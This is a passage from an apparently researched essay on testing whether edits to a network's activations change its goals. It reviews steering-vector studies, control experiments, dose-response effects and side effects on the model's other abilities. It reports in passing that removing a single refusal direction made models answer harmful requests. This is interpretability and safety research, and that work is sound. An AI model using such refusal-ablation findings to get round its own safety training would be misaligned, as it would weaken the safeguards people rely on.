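Researchers have tested the first premise in language models most thoroughly for facts, which are easier to check than goals. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly to test whether knowing where the model stores a fact helps to edit it.

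To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing. Take the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of", which GPT-J completes with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations around one layer, leave the rest noisy, and see how much of the lost probability returns:

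$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring a layer brought the probability back to 0.6, the layer's tracing effect would be 0.65, which would suggest that it carries much of the information.

They then used the weight-editing method ROME to replace each fact with a false one. They scored each edit by the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6, its usual layer, and more than 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. Tracing often placed the facts in other layers. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

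Since ROME works almost everywhere, it left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points, even though much of the variation was still unexplained.

Their suggested explanation is that information about a fact builds up over many layers, and a strong edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. They admit that this is puzzling, because a model's layers are not interchangeable and swapping them badly damages the model.

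If goals work in a similar way, an edit could override the old goal without touching the place where it is stored. An edit that fails may have been made in the right place but done badly. However, Hase and colleagues studied facts rather than goals, using short English statements and models with no more than 6 billion parameters. A fact has one right answer, whereas a goal affects many different choices. Tracing is still useful despite their result, because it shows where the network carries information. Editing shows where a change can alter the output, which may be somewhere else.

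Wang and Veitch found the same problem with truthfulness, which is closer to a goal. They used Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Following an earlier method, they picked the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones and steered the model through those heads. This made its answers more truthful than steering through 16 random heads did, by far more than chance would explain. They seemed to have found where the model represents truthfulness.

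They then replaced the earlier method's steering vectors with edits trained to make the model favour true answers as strongly as possible. With these edits, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five matched full fine-tuning, though none of the five distinguished true answers from false ones well. The chosen heads had seemed special largely because the first edits were weak. When the method for finding edits is strong enough, edits in many places can produce the same behaviour, so success in one place is weak evidence of what that place represents.

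### Multiple-choice answers and open answers

The second premise, that the system did what the new goal calls for, depends on how researchers measure the behaviour. With language models, they often use multiple-choice questions because these are easy to score. Only one of the two answers shows the desired behaviour, and the researchers compare the probabilities of both answers before and after the edit.

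Success on one behaviour can mislead. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024), Pres, Ruis and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility, meaning here a willingness to let people change it. They asked whether it would authorize a change that made its tone more formal. When the options "Yes" and "No" appeared below the question, the steered model chose "Yes". Without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization.

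If the model had acquired the goal of accepting correction, removing two lines of text shouldn't have mattered. The steering vector came from multiple-choice prompts, so it may have captured something about choosing between printed answers. Multiple-choice scores for the same behaviour can be high, and *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) reports 90% accuracy on corrigibility questions with the same kind of vector.

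Pres and colleagues also measured how likely the steered model was to produce corrigible and uncorrigible replies to 50 open questions. In the quarter of cases where the original model's preference was weakest, steering made the uncorrigible replies slightly less likely but didn't make the corrigible ones more likely. That could be enough for someone who only wants to suppress a behaviour, but it is weak evidence that the model has started to pursue the opposite behaviour.

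Open answers can also hide an edit's effect. When Pres and colleagues steered the same model towards short-sightedness, they asked it to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. Its answer was to wait, so the edit seemed to have failed. But the steered model had given "latter" and "immediate" a probability of 0.39 each, so another random draw could have made the edit look successful. "Immediate" was not among the unsteered model's ten most likely words.

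A model may also score highly on a behaviour while doing little else. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of famous people. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 100. Steered answers scored 90.8 for personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 the same model scored when prompted to show the trait. Across all the behaviours, however, steered answers scored only 44 for relevance to the question, compared with around 80 for prompted answers. The steered model often ignored the user's question and only displayed the behaviour.

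### Averages that hide backwards effects

Most steering results are averages over many inputs, and a good average can include many inputs on which the edit does the opposite of what its makers intended. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each question, they took the model's score for the answer that matches the behaviour, subtracted its score for the answer that doesn't, and compared the result with and without steering:

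$$\Delta m = m_{\text{steered}} - m_{\text{unsteered}}$$

A positive Δ*m* means that steering pushed the model towards the behaviour. Suppose Δ*m* is +2 on seven questions and −1 on three. The average is +1.1, which looks like a success, although steering pushed the model away from the behaviour on three of the ten questions.

In the actual results, the average effect was positive, but the edit shifted the model in the wrong direction on roughly a third of the inputs. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across individual behaviours. Such a shift doesn't always change the model's answer, since it may only slightly weaken a strong preference. Still, if the edit had given the model a new goal, we would expect the model to shift towards that goal on most of these inputs.

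The way researchers compute steering vectors partly explains the failures. The usual method averages the differences in activations over many pairs of positive and negative examples. Im and Li prove that this average is the best single vector for turning negative examples into positive ones, in the sense that it minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_+ - h_- - v \rVert^2$$

where *h₊* and *h₋* are the activations for the positive and negative example, and *v* is the vector. But the best vector on average can be a poor one for a particular input. If half the differences point north and half point east, the average points north-east and suits neither half.

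Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences pointed in similar directions. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), concludes that many behaviours don't correspond to a single direction, so adding one vector can only approximate them.

Very different vectors also achieved similar results. Braun and colleagues built vectors for each behaviour from seven types of prompt. The cosine similarity between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. No type of prompt was clearly better than the others on average. If two almost unrelated changes to a network produce about the same score, the score can't show which internal change happened.

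Studies disagree on whether activations can predict if an edit will work. If positive and negative examples of a behaviour have widely separated activations, the network presumably represents that behaviour clearly. Bas and Novak found no relationship between this separation and steering success across their 50 behaviours (*r* = −0.045, *p* = 0.76), but Braun and colleagues did find one.

Bas and Novak measured the gap between the positive and negative averages, while Braun and colleagues compared the gap with how widely the examples are scattered around those averages. A large gap means little if the two groups still overlap. The studies also used different models and behaviours, and one graded written answers while the other compared the scores of two fixed answers, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Even if a good measure of separation predicts steering success, it would predict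 only whether the expected behaviour appears, and a changed goal is just one possible reason for that.

### When one behaviour is enough

Single-behaviour tests are easy to run and are enough for many purposes. A multiple-choice question takes one forward pass and needs no judge, so Braun and colleagues could compare seven ways of building a vector for each of 36 behaviours, using 500 test questions each time. Testing whether a system finds new routes to a target or gives up other things for it takes much more work, which would be wasted on an edit that can't produce even the most obvious behaviour.

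A simple test can also refute a claim that an edit changed a goal. If an edit is supposed to make a mouse pursue a certain spot, and the mouse never goes there in an open maze with a clear path, that is strong evidence against the claim, because a mouse with that goal would very likely go there.

But a negative result is convincing only if the researcher has tried a range of doses and settings, and has measured how likely the behaviour became as well as whether it appeared. Wise pointed out that a rat might never eat in a cage that also contains water, if its electrode triggers drinking at a lower current than eating. An experimenter who used only that cage would wrongly conclude that the site has nothing to do with eating. Similarly, steering greatly changed the answer probabilities of Pres and colleagues' short-sighted model, but a test based only on its one printed answer would have missed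 the change.

Sometimes only the behaviour matters. A company that steers a chatbot to be less rude needs to know how often it is rude, but not whether its goal has changed. A single measure is enough for this purpose if the test resembles actual use and the company checks how many conversations get worse as well as the average. The company also has to keep checking if the chatbot's users or tasks change, because the score doesn't guarantee that the improvement will carry over. A claim that the system's goal has changed has to hold in those new situations too.

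## Controls that rule out mere disturbance

A large enough change to almost any part of a network will change its behaviour. If an agent can only move up, down, left or right, some of these changes will produce the move the experimenter wanted by chance. The simplest alternative explanation for a successful edit is therefore that it disturbed the network and happened to produce the wanted behaviour.

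To rule out mere disturbance, researchers compare the edit with others that disturb the network about as much but have nothing to do with the target. If the edit does no better than these controls, there is no effect specific to the target to explain. Passing these controls doesn't show that the edit changed a goal rather than a belief. An edit that made the maze mouse see cheese in the wrong place would pass them all, because its effect depends on what the edited activations represent.

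### Running the controls

The experimenter first sets the dose. The norm of a list of activations is its length as a vector, and it differs between models and layers, so the same vector may be a slight push in one network and a violent one in another. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, therefore set the length of the added vector as a fraction *c* of the activation norm:

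$$a' = a + c\,\lVert a \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

If the activations have a norm of 50 and *c* is 0.2, the added vector has a length of 10, whatever the original length of *v*. Across several Qwen3 models, the raw steering vectors ranged in length from 12% to 27% of the activation norm, with no clear relation to model size. Larger models seemed easier to steer with these raw vectors, but the trend disappeared when Wu and colleagues corrected for the vectors' lengths.

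With the dose set, the experimenter can proceed as follows:

1. Apply the steering vector to a set of test inputs and measure the behaviour, such as how often the agent heads for the target.
2. Draw random directions, scale each to the length of the added vector, and repeat the test at the same layer and on the same inputs.
3. Reverse the sign of the steering vector and test again.
4. Repeat all of this at several doses.

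The scaling in step 2 is called norm matching. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) also kept their random directions at right angles to one another. Researchers who edited an agent playing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban used random probes as a similar control.

Reversing a vector's sign helps because damage depends mostly on the size of the push, so a vector that merely damages the network should do similar harm whether it is added or subtracted. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Adding the vector raised the model's score for the truthful answer by 4.23, and subtracting it lowered the score by 3.90. A vector that works in only one direction is harder to interpret, but that doesn't prove it merely causes damage. The maze study's cheese vector worked only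 when subtracted, but subtracting it often had the same effect as removing the cheese, which random damage would not explain.

Random directions can also change a model's behavior. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high doses. The steering vector had a much larger effect. At the higher dose, adding it moved the outcome to 33.9 points above the random direction's result, and subtracting it moved the outcome to 24.9 points below. Comparing the steered model only with the unedited one would have included the general disturbance in the vector's measured effect.

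### How many random directions are enough

If the steering vector were just another random direction, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all the directions by effect. With *N* random directions, it would come first with probability 1/(*N* + 1). If *k* of the random directions do at least as well as the steering vector, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{N + 1}$$

With 24 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/25, or 0.04. If one of them has as large an effect as the steering vector, the p-value rises to 2/25, or 0.08, and the result misses the usual threshold of 0.05. With a single random direction, the p-value can't fall below 0.5, however many prompts the experimenter tests. Testing more prompts measures each direction's effect more precisely, but it doesn't show how much random directions differ from one another.

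Luo and colleagues started with too few control directions to reach their significance threshold of 0.01. They planned to compare their vector with three kinds of control, using 100 directions of each kind. The smallest possible p-value was 1/101, and correcting for three comparisons tripled it to 0.0297. They then increased the number to 320 of each kind, which lowered the corrected minimum to 0.0093.

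### Why random directions are a weak control

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. Their cosine similarity is typically about 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. For 5,000 dimensions that is 0.014, about what Luo and colleagues measured between their random directions and the steering vector. A random vector of length 10 therefore moves the activations by only about 0.14 along any direction that affects the network's behavior. A steering vector of the same length can move them further along that direction even if it is only roughly aligned with it.

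Luo and colleagues also measured the effect of directions that partly overlap with the steering vector:

| Cosine similarity to the steering vector | Effect, as a share of the steering vector's own |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Directions with a similarity of 0.30 to the vector had almost three quarters of the full effect. Beating random directions therefore shows that the vector points roughly the right way, but many other vectors would do nearly as well. These figures come from one layer of one model and pool directions made in different ways.

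Controls are more informative when they disrupt the model's output as much as the edit does. Vectors of equal length can disrupt it by very different amounts, because a network responds more strongly to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues scaled every direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. They measured the change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

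Shuffled labels make a harder test. The experimenter swaps the positive and negative labels within randomly chosen pairs of examples and recomputes the average difference in activations. The new vector comes from the same activations and arithmetic, but the labels no longer mean anything. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran all three controls on 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and dose, with 20 control directions of each kind. The steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the controls had average effects close to zero. The steering vector's effect was above the 97.5th percentile for random directions in 105 combinations, for random directions with matched disruption in 92, and for shuffled-label directions in 79.

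Failing against shuffled labels is not conclusive, though, because a shuffled vector can still resemble the real one. If the differences between positive and negative examples all lie along one line, shuffling cancels most of them, but the remainder lies on the same line, and scaling it up restores much of the original vector. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the real one. Four had a larger effect than the real one, which gave a p-value of 5/321, or 0.016, and the steering vector failed the test. All four had similarities above 0.8, so they were more like imperfect copies of the real vector than alternatives to it. Using more pairs of examples doesn't automatically solve this, because the part that survives shuffling and the length of the shuffled vector shrink together.

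A vector for an unrelated concept is a better control for the possibility that steering towards any meaningful concept would have the same effect. Wu and colleagues steered models towards Paris and measured how much more likely words about Paris became compared with words about Tokyo. To pass, the Paris vector had to raise this difference, the Tokyo vector had to lower it, and random directions had to do neither. Between 71% and 100% of their 24 concepts passed, depending on the model. If an edit is meant to make an agent pursue a gem, the corresponding control is a vector for another object the agent recognizes.

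Activations from matched inputs are also a good control, because the network itself produced them. The maze researchers had this control when they swapped in channel values from mazes with the cheese in the same place. Those swaps also disturbed the network, so the evidence is how much more often the mouse changed its move when the values came from mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

Even a vector that passes these tests may not do what its name suggests. Luo and colleagues tested their vectors on 64 facts, once with a user who had the fact wrong and once with a user who had it right. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, the edited model scored higher when the user was wrong, but in three it scored lower when the user was right. Those three edits seem to have made the model contradict its users whether or not they were right.

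### An edit that did no better than a random one

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a random-direction control can change the interpretation of a result. The researchers studied GPT-OSS-20B in a 9×9 text grid, where the model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move, and the researchers could interrupt the reasoning at any point and make the model choose a move immediately.

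The edit changed the activations for up to 12 tokens (words or parts of words) at the end of the reasoning. This seemed a promising place because a small separate network could use these activations to predict fairly well how settled the model was on a move. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a prediction based on the length of the reasoning.

Adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random vector of the same length. Without the random control, someone might have reported the targeted edit as having a weak but real effect. Replacing a small part of the activations with values from a case where the model preferred another move never produced that other move. Replacing all the activations at those tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases.

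Changing the text worked much better. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning the model had written for another, in which it had chosen a different move. Across 396 such combinations, the model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much reasoning they transplanted. The move it had originally chosen for the prompt got only 0.13 to 0.17. When they added a single sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it whenever its confidence in its final move was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where its confidence was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

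The model's choice was therefore not fixed at this stage, so the targeted edit must have failed for another reason. The vector may have been wrong, or the researchers may have added it in the wrong place. They had no steering vector known to work in this model, so they couldn't check whether their method would have detected a good one. The result shows that one can predict something from a set of activations without being able to control it by editing them, but the model may still use these activations.

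### Why dose-response curves bend

If a vector has a specific effect, a small dose should have a small effect and a larger dose a larger one, up to a point. Wu and colleagues found that the effect of their concept vectors rose, peaked at low to intermediate doses, and then fell. In the maze study, increasing the top-right vector beyond full strength added little effect, and a very high dose made the mouse's choices incoherent.

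Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, explain such curves by assuming that a network's activations normally stay in a limited region, and that later layers work reliably only near that region. They measure the model's preference by its log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the wanted answer divided by that of the unwanted one. With α for the dose, their formula is

$$\text{log-odds}(\alpha) = (k\alpha + \beta)\,D(\alpha) + b, \qquad D(\alpha) = \left(1 + \frac{(\alpha - \alpha_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

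The first factor grows in proportion to the dose. The second, which the paper calls validity decay, is close to 1 while the activations are near their normal region and shrinks as they move away. Here α₀ is the dose that brings the activations closest to that region, and *L* and *p* control how quickly validity falls.

In the simple case where *k* = 1, β = *b* = α₀ = 0, *L* = 100 and *p* = 1, doses of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 change the log-odds by about 1.9, 4, 5, 4 and 2.4. The effect is almost proportional to the dose at first, but it peaks at 10 and then declines. With *p* = ½, it would level off instead. An experimenter who tried only a dose of 40 would conclude that the vector was weak.

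The formula fits most of Xu and colleagues' curves with *R²* above 0.95. However, it has nine adjustable parameters, including separate decay parameters for positive and negative doses, and a formula that flexible can fit many smooth curves. The good fit therefore doesn't prove that the activations left a normal region.

The same study also tracked whether the model could still give coherent and relevant answers. It did this best near a dose of zero and got worse as the dose increased in either direction. The most useful evidence therefore comes from doses where the behaviour is already changing but the answers are still coherent and relevant. If the behaviour appears only once the answers stop making sense, disturbance is the more likely explanation.

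### Separating the angle from the norm

Adding a steering vector turns the activations towards it and usually changes their norm as well. Suppose the activations have a norm of 10 and are at right angles to the steering vector. Adding the vector with a length of 10 brings their cosine similarity with it to 0.71 and their norm to 14.1. Doubling the added length to 20 brings these to 0.89 and 22.4, so most of the turning comes from the first half of the added length.

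Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, control the two effects separately:

$$a' = \rho\,\lVert a \rVert\left(\gamma s + \sqrt{1 - \gamma^2}\,u\right)$$

Here *s* is the steering vector and *u* is the part of the original activations at right angles to it, both scaled to length 1. The experimenter chooses γ, the new cosine similarity, and ρ, the change in norm.

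Simple classifiers were trained to recognize truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity from the activations of seven language models. They did almost as well when all the activations had the same norm, and barely better than chance when given only the norm, so for these concepts at least, the information is in the angle. But the norm affected how well the model kept working. With γ fixed at 0.7, increasing the norm by 20% cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8, while changing the steered behaviour by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

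This provides another check on disturbance. If the behaviour stays the same while the norm varies at a fixed angle, it probably isn't caused by activations that are too large or too small. The result also shows a limitation of norm matching, which equalizes the lengths of the added vectors but not of the resulting activations. A steering vector that already points partly in the same direction as the activations will lengthen them more, and turn them less, than a random vector of the same length.

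### Adding a direction and removing it

Adding a vector can show that a direction is enough to produce a behaviour. To find out whether the network needs the direction for that behaviour, one has to remove it. Removal deletes whatever part of the activations lies along the direction:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v$$

where *v* has length 1. This differs from subtracting a fixed dose. If the activations measure 3 along the direction, removal leaves 0, while subtracting 5 leaves −2 and may induce the opposite behaviour.

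In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tried both on two kinds of refusal. A model may refuse a harmful request because of its safety training, or refuse a harmless one because its instructions tell it to refuse everything. For safety refusals, a single direction was enough. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones.

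Refusal in general differed from safety refusal, even though the replies can look much the same. Wang and colleagues built sets of up to five directions from examples of refusing and agreeing to answer harmless questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing these directions did not stop refusals in any of the four situations they tested. In Qwen2.5 3B, removing them affected refusals but also made many answers incoherent. Removing the direction for safety refusals hardly reduced refusals that came from instructions.

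An experimenter can induce a behaviour without finding what normally produces it. For example, a vector that sends an agent to a new target may not be part of how the agent normally pursues its goals. To claim that one goal has replaced another, the experimenter also needs evidence that the edit suppresses pursuit of the old goal.

### Effects through a pathway the network doesn't normally use

An edit can pass the controls for random disturbance and still work in a way the unedited network never does. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes such a case. It arises when researchers patch a single direction of the activations, replacing only the component along that direction with its value from another input.

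Imagine activations with only two coordinates. The first differs between inputs, but later layers don't respond to it, so it is disconnected. The second strongly affects the output, but it is 0 for every normal input, so it is dormant. Input A gives (1, 0) and input B gives (5, 0). Copying the first coordinate from B to A gives (5, 0), which leaves the output unchanged. Copying the second changes nothing, because it is 0 for both inputs.

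We can also patch the diagonal direction, halfway between the two coordinates. The difference between the inputs is (4, 0), and its part along the diagonal is (2, 2). Adding this to A gives (3, 2). The second coordinate is now 2, which never happens in normal operation, and the output changes. The diagonal appears to carry the information that distinguishes A from B, although the network doesn't use that information here.

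Another group, also led by a researcher named Wu, disputed this interpretation in 2024. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, have since proposed a more general explanation and a simple check. They patch the complete activations at the same place and use the result as a reference, because this involves no choice of direction. If the activations are split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to roughly the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

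In the example above, patching everything turns A into (5, 0) and has no effect on the output. The diagonal part raises the second coordinate by 2, and the remaining part, (2, −2), lowers it by 2. A method that searches for the direction with the largest effect will select the diagonal part and leave out the part that cancels it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B to switch the model's verdict on a film review. Patching this direction just before the output changed the verdict three times as much as patching the complete activations. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of the full patch, with no reward for exceeding it.

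The maze edit doesn't show this kind of excess, since real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more reliably than the edit did. This suggests the edit's effect isn't abnormally large, but an edit can have a weaker effect than the real input and still work through an abnormal internal mechanism.

### Choosing the settings before the test

Every control becomes less informative if the experimenter chooses the settings by looking at the test results. Suppose someone tries 20 combinations of layer and dose, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work by luck. If the combinations are independent, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Neighbouring layers and doses usually give similar results, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

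The experimenter should choose the direction, layer and dose using data that are not used in the final test. Raj built each vector from one set of examples, chose the layer and dose on a second, then fixed everything before testing on a third. The average effect was 0.125 on the second set and 0.124 on the third, so the choice of settings had hardly inflated the result.

Choosing an edit's settings on separate data can also prevent false negatives. When Wu and colleagues used the same hand-picked dose and relative depth for five Qwen3 models, between 25% and 88% of concepts passed, depending on the model. When they chose the settings for each model on some concepts and tested on others, between 71% and 100% passed.

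If researchers choose a dose that works for the steering vector but don't do the same for the random control directions, the steering vector has an advantage. Luo and colleagues avoided this by setting the dose of each direction, real or random, from its effect on unrelated prompts before they measured the behaviour of interest.

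## Whether the edited system keeps its abilities

An edit can have a larger effect than every random edit it is compared with and still have changed only the system's abilities. For example, a researcher trying to change a mouse's goal may conclude that it no longer wants distant cheese, when it has only lost the ability to follow long corridors.

Failure is weak evidence about an agent's goal, even without an edit. Arghal and colleagues found that a language model navigating grids made fewer optimal moves as the grids grew larger and had more walls, although its task stayed the same. Someone who counted only optimal moves might have concluded that the model's goal of reaching the exit was weaker in the larger grids.

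Retargeting therefore requires both frequent success at the new target and unchanged skill. Skill needs three measurements. First, the researcher tests the system on unrelated tasks to see whether the edit did general damage. Second, the researcher compares how well the edited system reaches the new target with how well the unedited system reaches the same place when it has a reason to go there, as the mouse does when there is real cheese on the square. Third, the researcher asks for the old target again, or makes it worth pursuing again, and checks whether the edited system can still reach it. The edit has to stay in place for this last test because removing a steering vector always restores the old performance.

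The routes to the two targets should also be equally hard. Arghal and colleagues found no significant change in the model's performance when they reflected the grids, rotated them, or swapped the start with the exit. Similar transformations could provide matched routes to an old and a new target.

### A forecast about the maze network

Before the maze study's results came out, one respondent to a questionnaire about them gave a 30% chance that the influences on the mouse's choices would be roughly separate from its other abilities. If they were, one could edit where the mouse was trying to go without affecting its general maze-solving. The same respondent gave only a 10% chance that hand-editing at most 0.01% of the activations would easily send the mouse to a range of destinations.

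The small edit worked better than that forecast suggests. Mini and colleagues often redirected the mouse by changing just one of the 32,768 activations at one layer (about 0.003%), but it was hard to steer the mouse to distant targets.

The 30% forecast is harder to judge. The edited mouse still found its way through mazes to many of the marked spots, which takes some skill. But its path score was lower with the edit than with real cheese on the same square. The score falls whether the mouse prefers another place or gets lost, so either a weak pull towards the spot or slightly worse navigation would explain the difference.

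Researchers could distinguish a changed goal from damaged navigation by testing the mouse in mazes where the marked spot, the cheese and the top-right corner all lie at the end of the same path. Everything known to attract the mouse would then be in one place, so if the edited mouse took wrong turns more often than the unedited one, the edit would have damaged its navigation.

### Side effects in SteeringSafety

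Language models have many more abilities that an edit could damage. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to stop refusing harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias. They then looked for changes in these and other behaviours across 18 datasets, which included tests of reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as sycophancy.

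The comparison covered five methods. Three start from the difference between the average activations for positive and negative examples. CAA adds the resulting direction, DIM removes it, and ACE removes it and then sets the activations to their usual level for negative examples. The other two also add a direction. PCA uses the one along which the activations vary most, and LAT uses the one along which the differences between random pairs of activations vary most.

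Siu and colleagues call the unintended changes entanglement and measure them by

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d \in P}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

Here *P* is the set of datasets outside the steered behaviour, and *y* is the model's score on a dataset. Squaring gives large changes much more weight. If one score falls by 10 points and three others rise by 2 points each, the entanglement is about 5.3 points, and the single fall accounts for 89% of the total squared change.

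In the study, harmful changes make up 84.3% of the entanglement, measured as a share of the squared change. By count, 515 of the 990 changes were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero, so harmful changes were only somewhat more common than beneficial ones but tended to be much larger. Removing refusals changed the social behaviours by 12.9 points, almost entirely for the worse. It also changed the honesty scores, but only 30% of that squared change was harmful.

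Steering barely changed reasoning, with an entanglement of around one point for each behaviour steered. This is only weak evidence that retargeting would preserve reasoning, because the test was easy to pass. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single token, without writing out their reasoning. A separate test on long documents also found changes of at most 6.1 points, but the unedited Llama model got only 26.1% of those questions right. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the test could show little loss of ability in that model.

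The researchers also discarded any edit that greatly changed the model's output on ordinary instructions. When they steered against refusal or hallucination without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled.

In one of their datasets, the models had to choose between left-leaning and right-leaning opinions, and the score was the share of left-leaning choices. Steered versions of Llama gave no valid answer about two thirds of the time. The researchers therefore compared the probabilities of the two options. Scoring only the printed answers could have made a lost ability to answer in the required form look like a shift to the right.

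### Larger losses, and what causes them

Steering can reduce performance much more when models have to write out their reasoning. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that finds and adjusts activation features associated with a requested behaviour. They steered two Llama models towards 14 styles, such as humorous or empathetic, while the models answered 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

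| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 64.1% | 85.5% |
| Style requested in the prompt | 66.2% | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 46.3% | 73.4% |
| Both | 52.9% | 79.0% |

Steering the smaller model to be "educational" cut its accuracy to 24.7%, about the level of guessing. Sprejer and colleagues counted missing answers as wrong, so part of the drop may be because the model failed to finish answers properly, not because it lost knowledge.

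Most of the loss in accuracy seems to come from the edit and not from the requested style. Steering produced a stronger style than prompting on the smaller model, scoring 3.34 out of 5 against 2.98, so a style such as humor could itself have made the answers less accurate. But combining steering with prompting produced the strongest style on that model, 3.86, and the answers were more accurate than with steering alone.

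The same comparison would be useful for goals. If an unedited model keeps its other skills when prompted to pursue the new target, but the edited model loses some of them, then pursuing that target does not require losing those skills.

Auto Steer isn't unusually bad in this respect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and retraining, on two Gemma-2 models. The tests covered knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, instruction following, safety and fluency. No form of activation steering had a stronger effect than the best prompting method without causing more side effects overall, though some beat it on particular abilities. Weak edits sometimes improved unrelated scores, and steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed these gains, so a side effect isn't always general damage.

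An edit can also reduce a system's abilities by acting where it isn't needed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that intervenes only when a token's activations fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. In Llama-3.3-70B, neutral tokens fell on that side, so the method also corrected harmless text, and the model lost 16 points on MMLU. Using the same method to make the model more compassionate left its abilities largely unaffected.

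*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B fell almost in step with how far an edit moved its activations along directions unrelated to the target (*r* below −0.9 across six benchmarks). Predicting from the vector which behaviours will change is harder. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found that steering one of 67 behaviours shifted roughly 22 to 33 others, depending on the model, and that similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. A researcher therefore has to test a skill even when the edit points in a different direction.

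Coding and agent tasks need more of this testing. Ong and colleagues included coding requests, but their AI judge scored behaviours such as initiative and depth of explanation, not whether the code worked. Siu and colleagues leave agents to future work. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026), a steering vector controlled how often Qwen3-4B used tools such as a search engine, but at high strength the model began to produce malformed calls in one environment. At lower strength, the vector made the model use the search tool, which it could already do, and improved its answers to factual questions. Without the vector, the model hardly ever searched and got only 29% right.

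### Goal-directedness relative to ability

A measure of pursuit that takes ability into account would help here. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They compare an agent's average result with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

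$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

An agent scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if those abilities are weak, and 0 if it does no better than acting at random.

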